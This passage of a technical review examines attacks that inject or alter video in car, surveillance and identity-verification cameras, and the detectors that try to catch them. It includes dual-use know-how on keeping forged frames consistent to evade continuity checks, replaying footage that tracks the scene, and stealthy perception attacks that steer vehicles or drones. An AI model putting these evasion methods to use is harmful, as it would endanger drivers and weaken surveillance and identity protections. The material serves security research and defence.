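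Glare from low sun lowers colour saturation and can hide the corners that optical flow was following. A bump in the road blurs the whole picture for a frame or two. Windscreen wipers are a particular problem because they return about once a second in heavy rain. Each sweep can cover part of the view for several frames, so false alarms arrive in groups.

Lost data affects image checks less than checks on frame numbers. One packet from Peri and Wool's camera holds fewer than five of the frame's 1,216 rows, so losing it should barely change the histogram. Losing a whole frame has a larger effect, because the detector then compares two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart instead of a twentieth, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If ten frames in a row are lost, the car moves nearly eight metres between the two pictures, and the view may have changed enough to look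 like a cut.

A car could avoid some of these alarms with information it already has, such as whether its wipers are on, where the tunnels are on its map, and whether a frame number is missing. But an attacker can exploit every exception. If the detector ignores a jump after a lost frame, an attacker on the link can drop a frame just before the false video begins. If the detector is more tolerant in tunnels, the attacker can wait until the car enters one.

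### How far the results apply

Even the perfect score for full-frame stop signs does not rule out many false alarms. When a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 pairs, equivalent to just over eight minutes of driving at 20 Hz, that limit is 0.03 per cent, or about 22 false alarms an hour. The uncertainty is larger in practice because frames from the same streets on similar days are not independent. To show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in ten hours, a tester would need at least 30 hours of genuine video with no false alarms.

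Testing isolated pairs of frames also leaves out much of an attack. Peri and Wool did not measure how often the detectors caught the return to genuine video, how false alarms were spread over a journey, or how soon a car could have reacted. If the histogram check misses the start of an attack, it could still detect the return to genuine video, though late, so the misdetection rate for a whole attack could be lower than for a single pair.

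Two injected images are also too few to show how much the choice of image matters, though the gap between the results for the stop sign and the red light suggests that it matters a good deal. For their active defence, Peri and Wool used 204 stop-sign images from Mapillary, a collection of traffic-sign photographs from around the world. Running the same images through the passive detectors would show whether the perfect score depended on one photograph that was unusually easy to detect.

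Peri and Wool found that thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45 produced no errors, but they chose that range using the same recordings on which they measured the errors, and they did not report how it performed on BDD100K. A manufacturer has to fix the threshold, or a rule for adjusting it, before the car is driven in a snowstorm or on an unlit road. EVENT, the detector that predicts the next frame, flagged almost half of the genuine frames from a tram, even though its developers had set the thresholds separately for each recording.

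Peri and Wool do not give the frame rate of the 10,000 pairs, but their live attack ran at 10 Hz and their recordings for the active defence averaged about five frames a second. If the pairs came from similarly slow video, the car moved further between frames than it would at 20 Hz. Genuine neighbouring frames would then be more alike at 20 Hz, and the false alarm rate might be lower.

### Later tests

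Peri and Wool wrote their paper in 2024 and published it in 2025, in the workshop proceedings of the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. No one appears to have independently replicated their work. Nguyen and colleagues replaced whole frames on moving research vehicles in 2026, but they measured the steering and did not run an image detector.

The closest newer test uses other kinds of video. In *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026) collected 100 genuine videos of homes, offices and landscapes. They had generative AI tools continue the scene from the 100th frame of each video. They inserted this false segment, typically 125 to 262 frames long, and then let the genuine video resume. The false segment therefore began with a picture that closely matched the real one, unlike Peri and Wool's full-frame injections.

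To compare frames, the detector used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. It calculated the distance d between the lists for two consecutive frames, then compared this with the average distance μ and the standard deviation σ in a window of about 30 frames:

Z = (d − μ) / σ

The detector treated a comparison as suspicious if Z was above 1.5 and d was above 0.01. It then marked everything between the first and last suspicious comparisons as false, which covers the middle of the attack but can only be done after the attack is over.

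| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False frames caught | 53.6% |
| Flagged frames that were really false | 83.0% |
| Genuine frames flagged in the altered videos | about 4.6% |
| Genuine frames flagged in the untouched videos | 2.3% |
| Untouched videos with a false alarm | 5 of 100 |

The detector missed almost half of the false frames. One cause may be that the published procedure ignores a video unless it contains more than two suspicious comparisons. A clean insertion with one jump at each end produces exactly two. Umur and colleagues did not report how many attacks the detector missed for this reason.

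The detector raised false alarms in five of 100 videos. At 24 frames a second, the usual rate in this collection, the untouched videos last only about 26 minutes altogether, so there was one video with a false alarm for every five minutes of footage. A single video accounted for 406 of the 865 genuine frames flagged, which Umur and colleagues attribute to a sudden change of light or a jerk of the camera. They conclude that fixed thresholds do not suit videos with different amounts of movement. False alarms could be more common in video from a moving car, because ordinary frames might often exceed the minimum distance of 0.01, which filtered out small movements in these mostly calm scenes.

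Comparing frames still worked much better than judging each one alone. Umur and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise false frames from the same DINOv3 features. With its standard threshold, it caught 22 per cent of the false frames, and only 31 per cent of the frames it flagged were false. Since 29 per cent of all frames were false, flagging frames at random would have been almost as precise.

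Another test of single-image detectors produced a similar result for patches. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) covered pedestrians in a traffic camera's video with pieces of background from earlier frames. They then tested three existing models that look for signs of editing on the altered and original frames. The models classified 50 to 55 per cent of the frames correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and wrongly flagged many of the originals. The researchers suggest that models trained on this kind of forgery might do better. They did not test a detector that compares neighbouring frames.

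In driving video, the three-camera detector AD² has the best recent result, a perfect score in simulated tests that included no inserted photographs. Some test examples had an altered first frame and a genuine second one. AD² correctly classified these as normal, whereas a simple continuity check would flag them. But only 1,780 of the examples were normal, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 Hz.

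## What changes when the camera is fixed or the video is recorded?

Consecutive genuine frames from a camera on a wall differ from one another much less than those from a moving car, because only the people, objects and light in the scene can change. A continuity check can therefore use a stricter threshold, and a picture of another place will stand out. But an intruder who wants to stay hidden can inject footage that the same camera recorded a few minutes earlier, which the check may miss because it shows the same empty corridor in nearly the same light.

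Such a recording can join the live video almost without a jump. With the sensor noise assumed earlier, the mean squared difference between two frames of a still scene is about 8, whether both are live or one is recorded. If the corridor has become 3 brightness levels lighter since the recording, the difference at the join is about 17. Someone switching on a lamp would cause a far larger jump in genuine video. The check for too little change can also fail, because surveillance cameras usually compress their video, and a single repeated image of an empty corridor can then look normal.

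According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Replace IP Camera Feed With Fake Footage*, researchers at the security company Forescout replaced a network camera's live picture with recorded footage in four steps by exploiting the camera's unencrypted streaming protocols.

### A replay that follows the scene

An old recording is easy to spot once the scene has changed, for example if it shows sunlight at night. Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System*, built an attack that avoids this. Their program runs on the hijacked camera, which in their tests was a webcam attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Whenever nothing is moving, the program makes a new recording and discards the old one. It counts the scene as moving if more than 0.5 per cent of the pixels change noticeably between frames, which would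 be about 10,000 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. Switching on a lamp counts as movement, so the program waits for the scene to settle and then records it in the new light.

After the program recognises the intruder's face, it waits until the live scene is still again before starting the replay, because a person vanishing in the middle of the corridor would cause a visible jump. The genuine video up to that point includes the intruder's face, which could help investigators later.

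Nagothu and colleagues showed that the attack works, mostly indoors, but did not measure how often a continuity check or a guard would notice it. They expect it to work less well on a busy street, where the scene is rarely still enough to record. They also rule out two familiar defences. Each sensor's noise pattern can identify its camera, but checking it does not expose the attack because the false frames come from the right camera. A watermark does not help if the system adds it after the program has swapped the frames.

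### Traces of the power grid

Mains electricity can reveal that a replayed video was recorded earlier. In the United States, the mains frequency stays within about 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz, rising and falling as supply and demand change. These fluctuations are nearly the same throughout a power grid at any moment. The hum of electrical equipment follows them, so a nearby microphone can pick them up.

Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, compared the frequency in a camera's sound with the frequency measured directly from the power supply. Their measure was the correlation coefficient, whose standard form is:

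ρ = Σ (pₙ − p̄)(aₙ − ā) / √(Σ (pₙ − p̄)² · Σ (aₙ − ā)²)

Here pₙ is a reading from the power supply, aₙ is the matching reading from the sound, and p̄ and ā are their averages. Suppose four readings from the supply differ from 60 Hz by 10, 5, −5 and −10 thousandths of a hertz. If the live sound gives 11, 4, −4 and −11, the correlation is 0.99. If a replay gives −5, 5, 10 and −10, the correlation is 0.10.

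The detector raises an alarm when the correlation falls below 0.8. It calculates the correlation over a window of sound that moves forward five seconds at a time. Windows of 30 and 60 seconds separated live sound from replayed sound well, but windows of 10 seconds caused many false alarms. The method also detected a replay on a cheap commercial camera made by Foscam. Nagothu and colleagues presented these results as graphs and gave no overall false alarm or misdetection rates.

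The long window delays the alarm because, five seconds into a replay, 25 of the 30 seconds in the window are still genuine. A guard can probably tolerate that delay, but a car might already have stopped for a fake sign.

This detector also checks the sound, not the picture, so an attacker who replaced only the picture would leave the genuine hum in place and pass the test. The attack that Nagothu and colleagues built replaces both the picture and the sound, because a guard who heard footsteps in an apparently empty corridor might become suspicious.

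The picture itself can contain a trace of the mains frequency, because mains-powered lamps flicker at twice that frequency. Whole frames captured at 30 per second are too far apart to follow a flicker of 100 or 120 Hz. But many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a frame one after another, so a frame with 480 rows provides 480 brightness readings at slightly different times.

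Both versions have practical drawbacks. Lykourinas and Skodras note in *Video Surveillance Authentication* that each camera needs extra hardware to measure the power supply. The picture version needs indoor lamps, and the sound version needs audible traces of the mains, which battery-powered cameras may not pick up reliably. Their alternative hides the frequency readings inside the compressed video, so it isn't a passive check.

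Wyton and Rehman's *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) reports flicker of similar strength in real and AI-generated video. Using flicker strength to tell them apart gave an area under the curve of 0.51, little better than guessing. Flicker therefore doesn't show that a video is real unless it matches an independent record of the grid. For example, two AI recreations of a real scene from a 50 Hz region flickered as if the lamps were on a 60 Hz supply.

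When Wyton and Rehman compared sound recordings with such a record, only 38 per cent contained a usable trace. The method separated true recording times from false ones perfectly for those recordings, but the area under the curve fell to 0.774 over all 40 recordings in the test. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence of forgery. Wyton and Rehman also exclude attackers who add a genuine trace from the right grid and time.

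Other researchers have compared the video with other kinds of signals from the same room. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a review by Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, describes SurFi, which detects how people disturb Wi-Fi signals as they move. If the Wi-Fi signal indicates that someone is walking while the video shows an empty room, the video is probably a replay. SurFi detected up to 95.1 per cent of such attacks, but it cannot identify which frames are false.

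A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes comparing the clocks of all the cameras in a system. A replayed feed would lag behind the others by the age of the recording. This metadata check requires capture times that the attacker cannot forge.

### Small alterations instead of a replay

An attacker can also alter the live picture slightly instead of replacing it. *DFA* (Nchelem, Singh and Mouratidis, 2025) describes an attack that blends recorded footage into the live frames once the scene is stable. In the paper's tests, the altered frames had an average structural similarity of about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a replay and 0.40 for ordinary frame injection. The comparison with replay is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports a similarity of about 0.95 for replayed frames.

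Light blending also limits what the attacker can hide. If a frame is 90 per cent live video and 10 per cent a recording of the empty scene, an intruder keeps 90 per cent of their contrast with the background. Such a frame might pass a continuity check and still show the intruder clearly.

Nchelem, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in a follow-up, *Detection of Dynamic Frame Alteration in IoT Video Streams*, that three standard machine-learning detectors had an average accuracy of only about 20 per cent against these alterations, compared with 84 per cent against replays and 71 per cent against frame injection. An accuracy of 20 per cent is strange for a detector with two possible answers, because reversing every answer would raise it to 80 per cent. The figure makes more sense as the share of altered frames that the detectors caught, which is 17 to 19 per cent in one of the paper's tables.

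The new detector in the follow-up monitors the device's frame rate, processor load, memory use and number of running programs instead of the images. It raises an alarm when at least two of these cross their thresholds. In a sample used to set the thresholds, the device handled 28 to 30 frames a second normally and mostly 17 to 22 during an attack. The detector was 91 per cent accurate and caught 94 per cent of attacks, and 88 per cent of its alarms were correct.

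These results depend on the attack using the camera's own limited processor. An attacker who altered the video on a separate computer might not change the camera's processor load or memory use. Some attacks also cause little slowdown: the frame rate barely changed when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the images on their research vehicles. Nchelem and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could miss an attack with no measurable effect on the device, and that its thresholds need adjusting for different hardware.

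### Searching a finished recording

A forensic analyst who receives a video file, perhaps as evidence for a trial, can take much longer than a live detector and can examine the frames before and after a suspicious moment. Tayfor and colleagues distinguish four ways to tamper with the sequence: inserting frames from elsewhere, deleting frames, duplicating frames from the same video, and shuffling their order.

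To find duplicates, an analyst looks for two stretches of video that match too closely. An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames, or about four billion possible pairs, so practical methods first reduce frames or groups of frames to short descriptions. One method in the review describes the differences between successive frames. It found 98 to 99 per cent of duplications in two collections of test videos, but it fails when the copied clip shows a static scene. Thousands of genuine frames of an empty corridor match one another, so a match there doesn't indicate copying. Nagothu and colleagues chose to replay this kind of scene.

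Deleting frames leaves a single join in the video and no false frames to detect. One method models how optical flow normally varies in a surveillance video and applies a statistical test for outliers. It was less accurate for deletions than for insertions and duplications. All 160 test clips came from two original videos, so the results may not apply to other scenes.

#### Compression history

The file's compression can provide further evidence. Video software stores some frames as complete pictures and most others as predictions from nearby frames, plus corrections for any errors. A complete picture and the predicted frames that follow it form a group. Husseini and Dugelay explain in *Towards Secure Authentication* that editing a video often means decompressing it, changing it and compressing it again. The second compression can leave recognisable traces of the first.

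Suppose the original groups are 12 frames long and begin at frames 1, 13, 25 and 37. If a forger deletes frames 15 to 19, the old frame 25 becomes frame 20 and the old frame 37 becomes frame 32. When the editing software compresses the video again, its new groups still begin at frames 1, 13, 25 and 37, so the old boundaries fall on the eighth frame of each new group after the first. A frame tends to be harder to predict from a frame in a different old group, so the corrections may be unusually large every 12 frames.

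Deleting exactly 12 frames would keep the old and new boundaries aligned and remove this clue. A second compression doesn't prove tampering, because people also recompress videos when they shorten or upload them. A live detector that receives uncompressed video, like the one in Peri and Wool's car, has no compression history to examine unless the attacker's images contain compression traces.

#### Breaks in the flicker of lamps

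Lin and Zang (2025), in *Integrating 1D-CNN and Bi-GRU for ENF-Based Video Tampering Detection*, used mains flicker to detect frame edits without a record of the grid's frequency. Cutting or inserting frames usually interrupts the flicker's rhythm. Their method first masks moving objects, because a person walking past also changes the brightness. It then averages the brightness of each row and joins the averages into one long signal. A neural network reads the signal in both directions and classifies the whole clip as normal or altered.

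Lin and Zang trained the network on 6,000 clips and tested it on 4,000 from other regions, half of them altered. Each original clip was about a minute long. Overall accuracy was 93.75 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for an earlier method that looks for breaks in the flicker's rhythm. Without the masking step, the network's accuracy fell to 85.56 per cent.

The table compares this result with methods from the review. The figures for optical flow and lamp flicker are accuracies, and the others are the share of forgeries each method found.

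| What the method examines | Deletion | Insertion | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | 75% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Averages of neighbouring groups of frames | 99% | 99% | Not reported |
| Features combined across a whole shot | 98.7% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Lamp flicker | 91.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The methods were tested on different videos, so the table can't show which is best. An accuracy above 90 per cent is also less impressive for continuous monitoring than for a single disputed clip. If Lin and Zang's method made errors equally often on genuine and altered clips, it would raise a false alarm on about 6 per cent of genuine one-minute clips. A camera that records all day produces 1,440 such clips, so the method would raise about 90 false alarms a day.

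### False faces in identity checks

Banks and other online services often ask customers to prove their identity by filming their own face. An attacker can instead use a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam but that can send any video. The video may be a real clip of the victim from social media, or a face swap that follows the attacker's movements live. A service can ask the user to nod or blink to catch a prepared clip, but a live face swap can follow those instructions.

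Continuity checks are of little use here because the false video can run for the whole session, with no switch from genuine video to detect. A genuine clip of the victim also contains normal faces, movement and changes between frames.

#### Compression traces in the picture

Husseini and Dugelay, at the French research institute EURECOM, look for signs that the video existed before the session. They propose that the identity service take uncompressed frames directly from the user's camera. A clip from the internet has normally been compressed, so traces of compression in the frames would suggest that someone injected the video.

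Their detector is a neural network that takes 224-by-224-pixel patches of single frames as input. They trained it on uncompressed videos and on copies compressed with four common methods, then tested it on a separate collection. The area under the curve was between 0.979 and 0.993 for those four methods, and 0.965 for a fifth that they had left out of training.

The detector's performance depends on how heavily the attacker's video is compressed. The area under the curve was 0.498, no better than chance, at the lightest setting of H.264, one of the most common compression methods. It rose to 0.948 at a heavier setting that still gives nearly flawless pictures.

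The published figures also imply a substantial false alarm rate. With the default H.264 setting, the detector caught 97 per cent of compressed patches, and about 87 per cent of the patches it flagged were compressed. If the test contained equal numbers of compressed and uncompressed patches, the detector wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the uncompressed ones. Combining many patches from one session might reduce the false alarm rate.

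Husseini and Dugelay tested general video collections rather than real identity checks. Many webcams compress their pictures before sending them to the computer, so genuine users could fail the test. A face swap made live from uncompressed video might pass it.

#### How the camera responds to requests

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks how a camera responds to setting changes, without examining the picture. Through the web browser, the detector asks the camera to change its frame height and frame rate several times. It records the settings requested, the settings the browser reports, the settings actually applied and the time each change takes. A physical camera often needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one can respond almost at once. A virtual camera may also report a change it has not made.

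Peri and Wool's active defence also changes the frame size, but Kurmankhojayev and colleagues use the changes to learn what kind of camera is responding. Browsers, devices and camera programs differ so much that no single response is decisive, so Kurmankhojayev's team trained machine-learning models on all the measurements.

The data covered 32,812 sessions, including 2,812 attacks, with a fifth held back for testing. The detector had an area under the curve above 0.9 but was much less useful at strict settings.

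| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say the first setting offers good usability, although it rejects about one genuine user in seven. If one session in a thousand were an attack, it would reject about 146 genuine users for each attack. They recommend combining the detector with other checks, which would allow a more lenient threshold.

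Only the EURECOM detector is content-based, and it does not compare frames. At false alarm rates of about 15 per cent, it caught 97 per cent of patches with default H.264 compression, while the camera-response detector caught 90 per cent of attacks. This does not show that examining the picture works better, because the first figure comes from patches that the researchers compressed themselves and the second from sessions on many kinds of phones and computers.

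## How does an attacker who keeps the frames consistent escape detection?

A passive detector has only the received pictures to judge by, whether they come from a car, a corridor or a phone. The argument that a careful attacker can get past it has three premises:

1. A passive detector calculates something from the frames and raises an alarm if the result falls outside a normal range.
2. The normal range has to include nearly all genuine video, or the detector would raise false alarms constantly.
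3. The result depends only on the frames, not on who made them.

A false stream passes a check if its results stay within the normal range. This is still true with more checks, because several checks together amount to one check with more conditions.

The argument doesn't show that anyone can make such a stream. The attacker has to make the car brake, or hide a person from a traffic camera, while staying inside the range. How hard this is depends on what the detector measures.

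### What each check demands of a forgery

The table lists what the false frames must preserve to pass each kind of check, and what the attacker needs for this.

| Check | What the false frames must preserve | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | A slight change in every frame, including sensor noise | A rough idea of the camera's noise |
| Colour histogram | The scene's mix of colours | Recent live video |
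| Optical flow | Corners that reappear a plausible distance away | Live video that lines up with the current frame |
| Prediction of the next frame | A smooth continuation of the last few frames | The same, with no sudden large changes |
| Run length and flicker | An unbroken run of normal length | A forgery that works in nearly every frame |
| Movement of the object | Growth and drift that fit the car's motion | The car's speed and the camera's geometry |
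| Several cameras | The same object in every overlapping view | Access to each camera's video and the cameras' positions |

Patch injection takes its background from the previous genuine frame, so it nearly meets the conditions for colour and optical flow. On varied driving video, both of the checks that Peri and Wool scored did no better than guessing against it. FlyTrap's umbrella pattern had much the same effect on a movement check.

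The attacker can gather much of the necessary knowledge in advance. A camera's focal length and typical noise should be similar in every car of the same model, so the attacker can buy or rent such a car and study its camera. The victim's speed changes from moment to moment, but the attacker can estimate it roughly from the live video.

Peri and Wool's attacker can alter only the previous frame, so the borrowed background is always one frame old, and its mismatch with the current frame depends on both the car's speed and the position of objects in the scene. With the camera used in the earlier stop-sign example, a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.75 metres between frames. A post 3 metres to one side and 20 metres ahead then shifts by about 8 pixels, and one 50 metres ahead by little more than 1. The edges of the borrowed band therefore fit better in the distance than close to the car. An attacker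 with enough computing power to alter the current frame would avoid this mismatch.

### A limit on every detector

Mathematics can put a ceiling on what any detector achieves, however clever its design. Let P(x) be the probability that genuine video produces a particular stream x, and Q(x) the probability that the attacker produces it. Every detector divides the possible streams into those it flags and those it accepts. Its detection rate D is the total of Q(x) over the flagged streams, and its false alarm rate F is the total of P(x) over the same streams. Subtracting one from the other gives:

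D − F = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)), summed over the flagged streams

This difference is largest when the detector flags exactly those streams that the attacker is more likely to produce than the genuine camera. Its largest value is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|, summed over all streams

The half is there because P and Q each add up to one, so the places where Q is larger balance those where P is larger. No detector can therefore do better than:

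D ≤ F + TV

Suppose that 90 per cent of genuine frame pairs show a small change, 8 per cent a medium one and 2 per cent a large one. For false pairs, the figures are 88, 9 and 3 per cent. Medium and large changes are each one percentage point more common in false pairs, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.02. A detector that flags every medium or large change catches 12 per cent of false pairs and flags 10 per cent of genuine ones. If the defender can accept false alarms on at most 5 per cent of genuine pairs, no detector based on the size of the change can catch more than 7 per cent of false pairs.

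In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) express the same limit in terms of error rates. The false alarm rate and the misdetection rate always add up to at least 1 − TV. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than guessing, and ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε.

The limit applies to whatever the detector measures. If a detector measures only colour histograms, the relevant distance is between genuine and false histograms, which cannot exceed the distance between the complete streams and may be far smaller. An attacker can therefore pass a histogram check with a forgery that a better detector would catch easily. The band copied in patch injection is one such forgery, because its first frame repeats the old sensor noise exactly.

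Nobody seems to have measured the distance between genuine and injected driving video, so the value of 0.02 is only an illustration. We can use the formula to calculate how good a forgery has to be, but not to determine whether an attacker can make one.

### Evidence over a long attack

The distance can grow as the attack goes on, because a detector can combine weak evidence from many frames. How fast it grows depends on how the flaws in one frame relate to those in the next. The table compares three forgeries, each with a single-frame distance of 0.02, over the 52 frames that Peri and Wool consider the minimum for stopping a car. The last column assumes that the detector makes one decision about all 52 frames, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

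| Flaw in the forgery | Distance after 52 frames | Most that any detector can catch |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable error in 2% of attacks, present in every frame | 0.02 | 7% |
| A measurement slightly off in every frame, with new random noise each time | 0.14 | 19% |
| An unmistakable error in 2% of frames, at random | 0.65 | 70% |

For the last forgery, the probability that all 52 frames are free of errors is 0.98⁵², or about 0.35, which leaves a distance of 0.65. For the first forgery, watching longer doesn't help, because all the frames contain the same evidence. Successive forged frames look much alike, so a real attack may often be closer to the first case than the last.

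A false alarm rate of 5 per cent would still be far too high for a car. At 20 Hz, 52 frames last 2.6 seconds, so the detector would raise a false alarm about every 52 seconds. If the defender reduces false alarms almost to zero, the ceilings fall to 2, 14 and 65 per cent.

Khazraei and colleagues track the growing evidence with a related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up over time and limits the total variation distance:

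TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

If every frame adds 0.001 to the divergence, this bound rises from 0.03 after one frame to 0.23 after 52. An earlier definition of stealth allowed the divergence to grow steadily, so a detector that runs long enough might notice the attack. Khazraei and colleagues require the divergence to stay below a fixed limit for as long as the attack lasts.

### Steering a machine through its camera

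Khazraei and colleagues also ask when a stealthy attack can do serious damage. They consider a machine that uses a camera to keep itself on course, such as a car staying in its lane. If the car drifts to the left, the attacker shifts the image so that the car still seems to be in the centre. The controller therefore makes no correction, and the car keeps drifting. Every false image shows ordinary driving in the middle of the lane.

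Attacks that keep the frames consistent are provably easier against machines that go off course quickly without control. A controller that corrects errors quickly can also make the attack easier to hide. It treats the false position as real and soon brings that position back to normal, so any discrepancy at the start of the attack disappears from the data the detector receives.

A simulated attack targeted a system that uses a camera to balance a pendulum upright. The attack made the pendulum fall away from the vertical, and in some versions the detector's error signal stayed at its usual level. The attacker knew how the pendulum moves and could also falsify readings from the sensor that measured its rotation speed. The proofs give conditions under which an attack is possible, so a machine that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

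*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated drone that follows a marker on a moving vehicle. The attacker chooses a false position for the drone and works out where the marker would appear and how large it would look from there. The marker's size follows the same rule as the stop sign's in the earlier example.

When the attacker falsified the images and the drone's other sensors together, the drone strayed up to 3 metres from its path. Two detectors raised alarms about 1 per cent of the time, the same as their false alarm rate. To escape detection, the attack had to start with a small error. In one task, when the starting error was ten times as large, the detectors caught 26 and 55 per cent of the attack.

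An attacker who falsified only the images did much worse. In one task, a detector based on the drone's physics caught 79 per cent of the attack when the drone was 0.4 metres off course, and all of it at 0.6 metres. The satellite positioning and motion sensors still gave the drone's true position, which did not match the images.

A fake stop sign need not create that contradiction. The sign makes the car brake, and the speed sensor correctly registers the braking. The motion sensors cannot independently check whether there is a sign at the junction. The detectors in the drone tests also compared position estimates with sensor readings rather than comparing successive frames, so the tests do not show whether the false images would have passed a continuity check.

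### Replayed video and small changes

Zhou, Chen and colleagues compare a crude forgery with a subtle one in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (first released in 2023, revised in January 2025). They used both to attack OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and ran most of their tests in a driving simulator.

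The crude attack replaced the live images with seven seconds of video recorded earlier behind another car on a straight road. The lane markings in the recording did not line up with the real ones, so in 72.6 per cent of runs the car drifted into the next lane without a collision. The researchers then chose the starting moment by comparing the recording with the live video frame by frame, which they admit might be impossible in a real attack. With this match, the car hit the vehicle ahead or something beside the road in 95.1 per cent of runs.

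Even the matched recording, which came from the same camera in the same lane and weather, caused a visible jump because the car ahead changed position and size. In the example Zhou and colleagues plotted, the last genuine frame and the first false one were much less alike than any other pair of neighbouring frames. They conclude that comparing consecutive frames would easily detect this attack.

The subtler attack leaves the scene in place and slightly alters some pixels on the vehicle ahead, so that OpenPilot overestimates the distance to it. The attacker's software adjusts the alteration from frame to frame as the vehicle moves and changes size. It also makes the estimated distance change gradually, because a sudden change might alert a detector that monitors the estimates.

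The altered frames had a similarity of 0.993 to the originals on the universal image quality index, a forerunner of SSIM on which identical pictures score one. This figure compares two versions of the same frame, so it does not directly measure continuity, but such small changes should hardly affect a continuity check. No pixel changed by more than 1.5 per cent of the brightness range, or about 4 levels out of 255. If every pixel in 1 per cent of the frame changed by 4 levels, the mean squared difference would rise by 0.16, compared with the 8 that sensor noise causes in the earlier example.

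With no safety systems active, this attack caused a collision in every run. With a simulated driver and basic limits on acceleration, it still succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs. In the main tests, the driver reacted to the altered picture only if the average change exceeded 15 per cent. When that threshold was lowered to 1 per cent, the success rate fell to 20.4 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on a real Lexus, which hit a mock vehicle built from plastic pipe. They assume a more powerful attacker than Peri and Wool do, one who knows the software in detail and can change each live frame before the system analyses it. They did not run a continuity detector on either attack.

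The attack also differs from inserting a sign, because changing the brightness by a few levels can distort a distance estimate, but faking a stop sign requires adding a whole new object to the picture. The study shows that frames can look continuous even when the system misperceives the scene, but it doesn't show how smoothly someone could add a sign.

### Making a pedestrian disappear

Removing an object changes the picture more than altering a few brightness levels does. The software that Hasan and colleagues described in August 2026 covers each pedestrian in a traffic camera's video with background from the most recent frame in which that part of the scene was empty, then blends in the edges. Because the camera doesn't move, the old background normally fits.

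The attack reduced the number of detected pedestrians by 97.59 per cent with the more successful of two object detectors and frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. It removed every detection from 94.48 per cent of the frames it attacked. Hasan and colleagues apparently used the same object detector to find the pedestrians and to count those that remained, so a different detector might have found pedestrians that the first one missed.

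The altered frames had a structural similarity above 0.996 to the originals, mainly because most of each picture was unchanged. Inside the altered regions, the similarity was only about 0.5 to 0.56, as expected when a wall replaces a person.

These results are weaker evidence about continuity than they may seem. Hasan and colleagues tested 191 frames, sampled once every two seconds from 28 videos, so they never compared consecutive frames. The three forensic models that did little better than chance also processed each frame separately. If a pedestrian stands still, the software may copy the same earlier background into successive frames. In uncompressed video, that region would then lack fresh sensor noise, as the first band does in patch injection.

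A pedestrian who reappears now and then could also trigger a flicker rule. At 20 Hz, a tracker with the settings described earlier keeps an object it has already found for 40 frames without a detection. If the attack succeeds on 94.48 per cent of frames, independently each time, it has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on 40 in a row. Hiding the pedestrian from the start is easier, because the tracker needs four consecutive detections to begin a track, and the chance that the attack fails on four given frames in a row is about 1 in 100,000. The occasional detection would look like an ordinary mistake by the object detector.

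The attack took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A 20 Hz camera leaves only 0.05 seconds per frame, so even the fastest version took about one and a half times as long as it could. Finding the pedestrians took roughly half the time, so a faster object detector would help. The method also needs a fixed camera, because an empty background captured two seconds earlier from a moving car would have the wrong size and perspective.

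### Video editing in real time

General video editing models could remove the need for a fixed camera, because they can redraw part of a moving scene to fit its surroundings. Until recently, most needed the whole clip before they could start. *LiveEdit* (2026) explains that such models often flicker badly without access to future frames, and describes a version that edits live video in short chunks at 12.66 frames a second.

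Two other models released in 2026 are faster and could keep up with a 20 Hz camera. *SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reached 24 frames a second at 1,280 by 704 pixels on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reached about 30 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 on a B200, a much more expensive data-centre processor.

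A model can edit frames as fast as they arrive and still return them late. The model by Xiao and colleagues collects eight frames before editing any of them, then takes 226 milliseconds to return the results. At 20 Hz, the first frame of each group waits 350 milliseconds for the eighth to arrive, so it is returned 576 milliseconds late. SANA-Streaming processes about 24 frames at a time, so at 20 Hz the first would wait more than a second before editing began.

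| System | Hardware | Can it process 20 frames a second? | Longest delay for a frame at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the vehicle ahead | Driver-assistance device | Yes | About 12 ms |
| Pedestrian removal | A100 | No | At least 74 to 172 ms |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | B200 | Yes | 576 ms |
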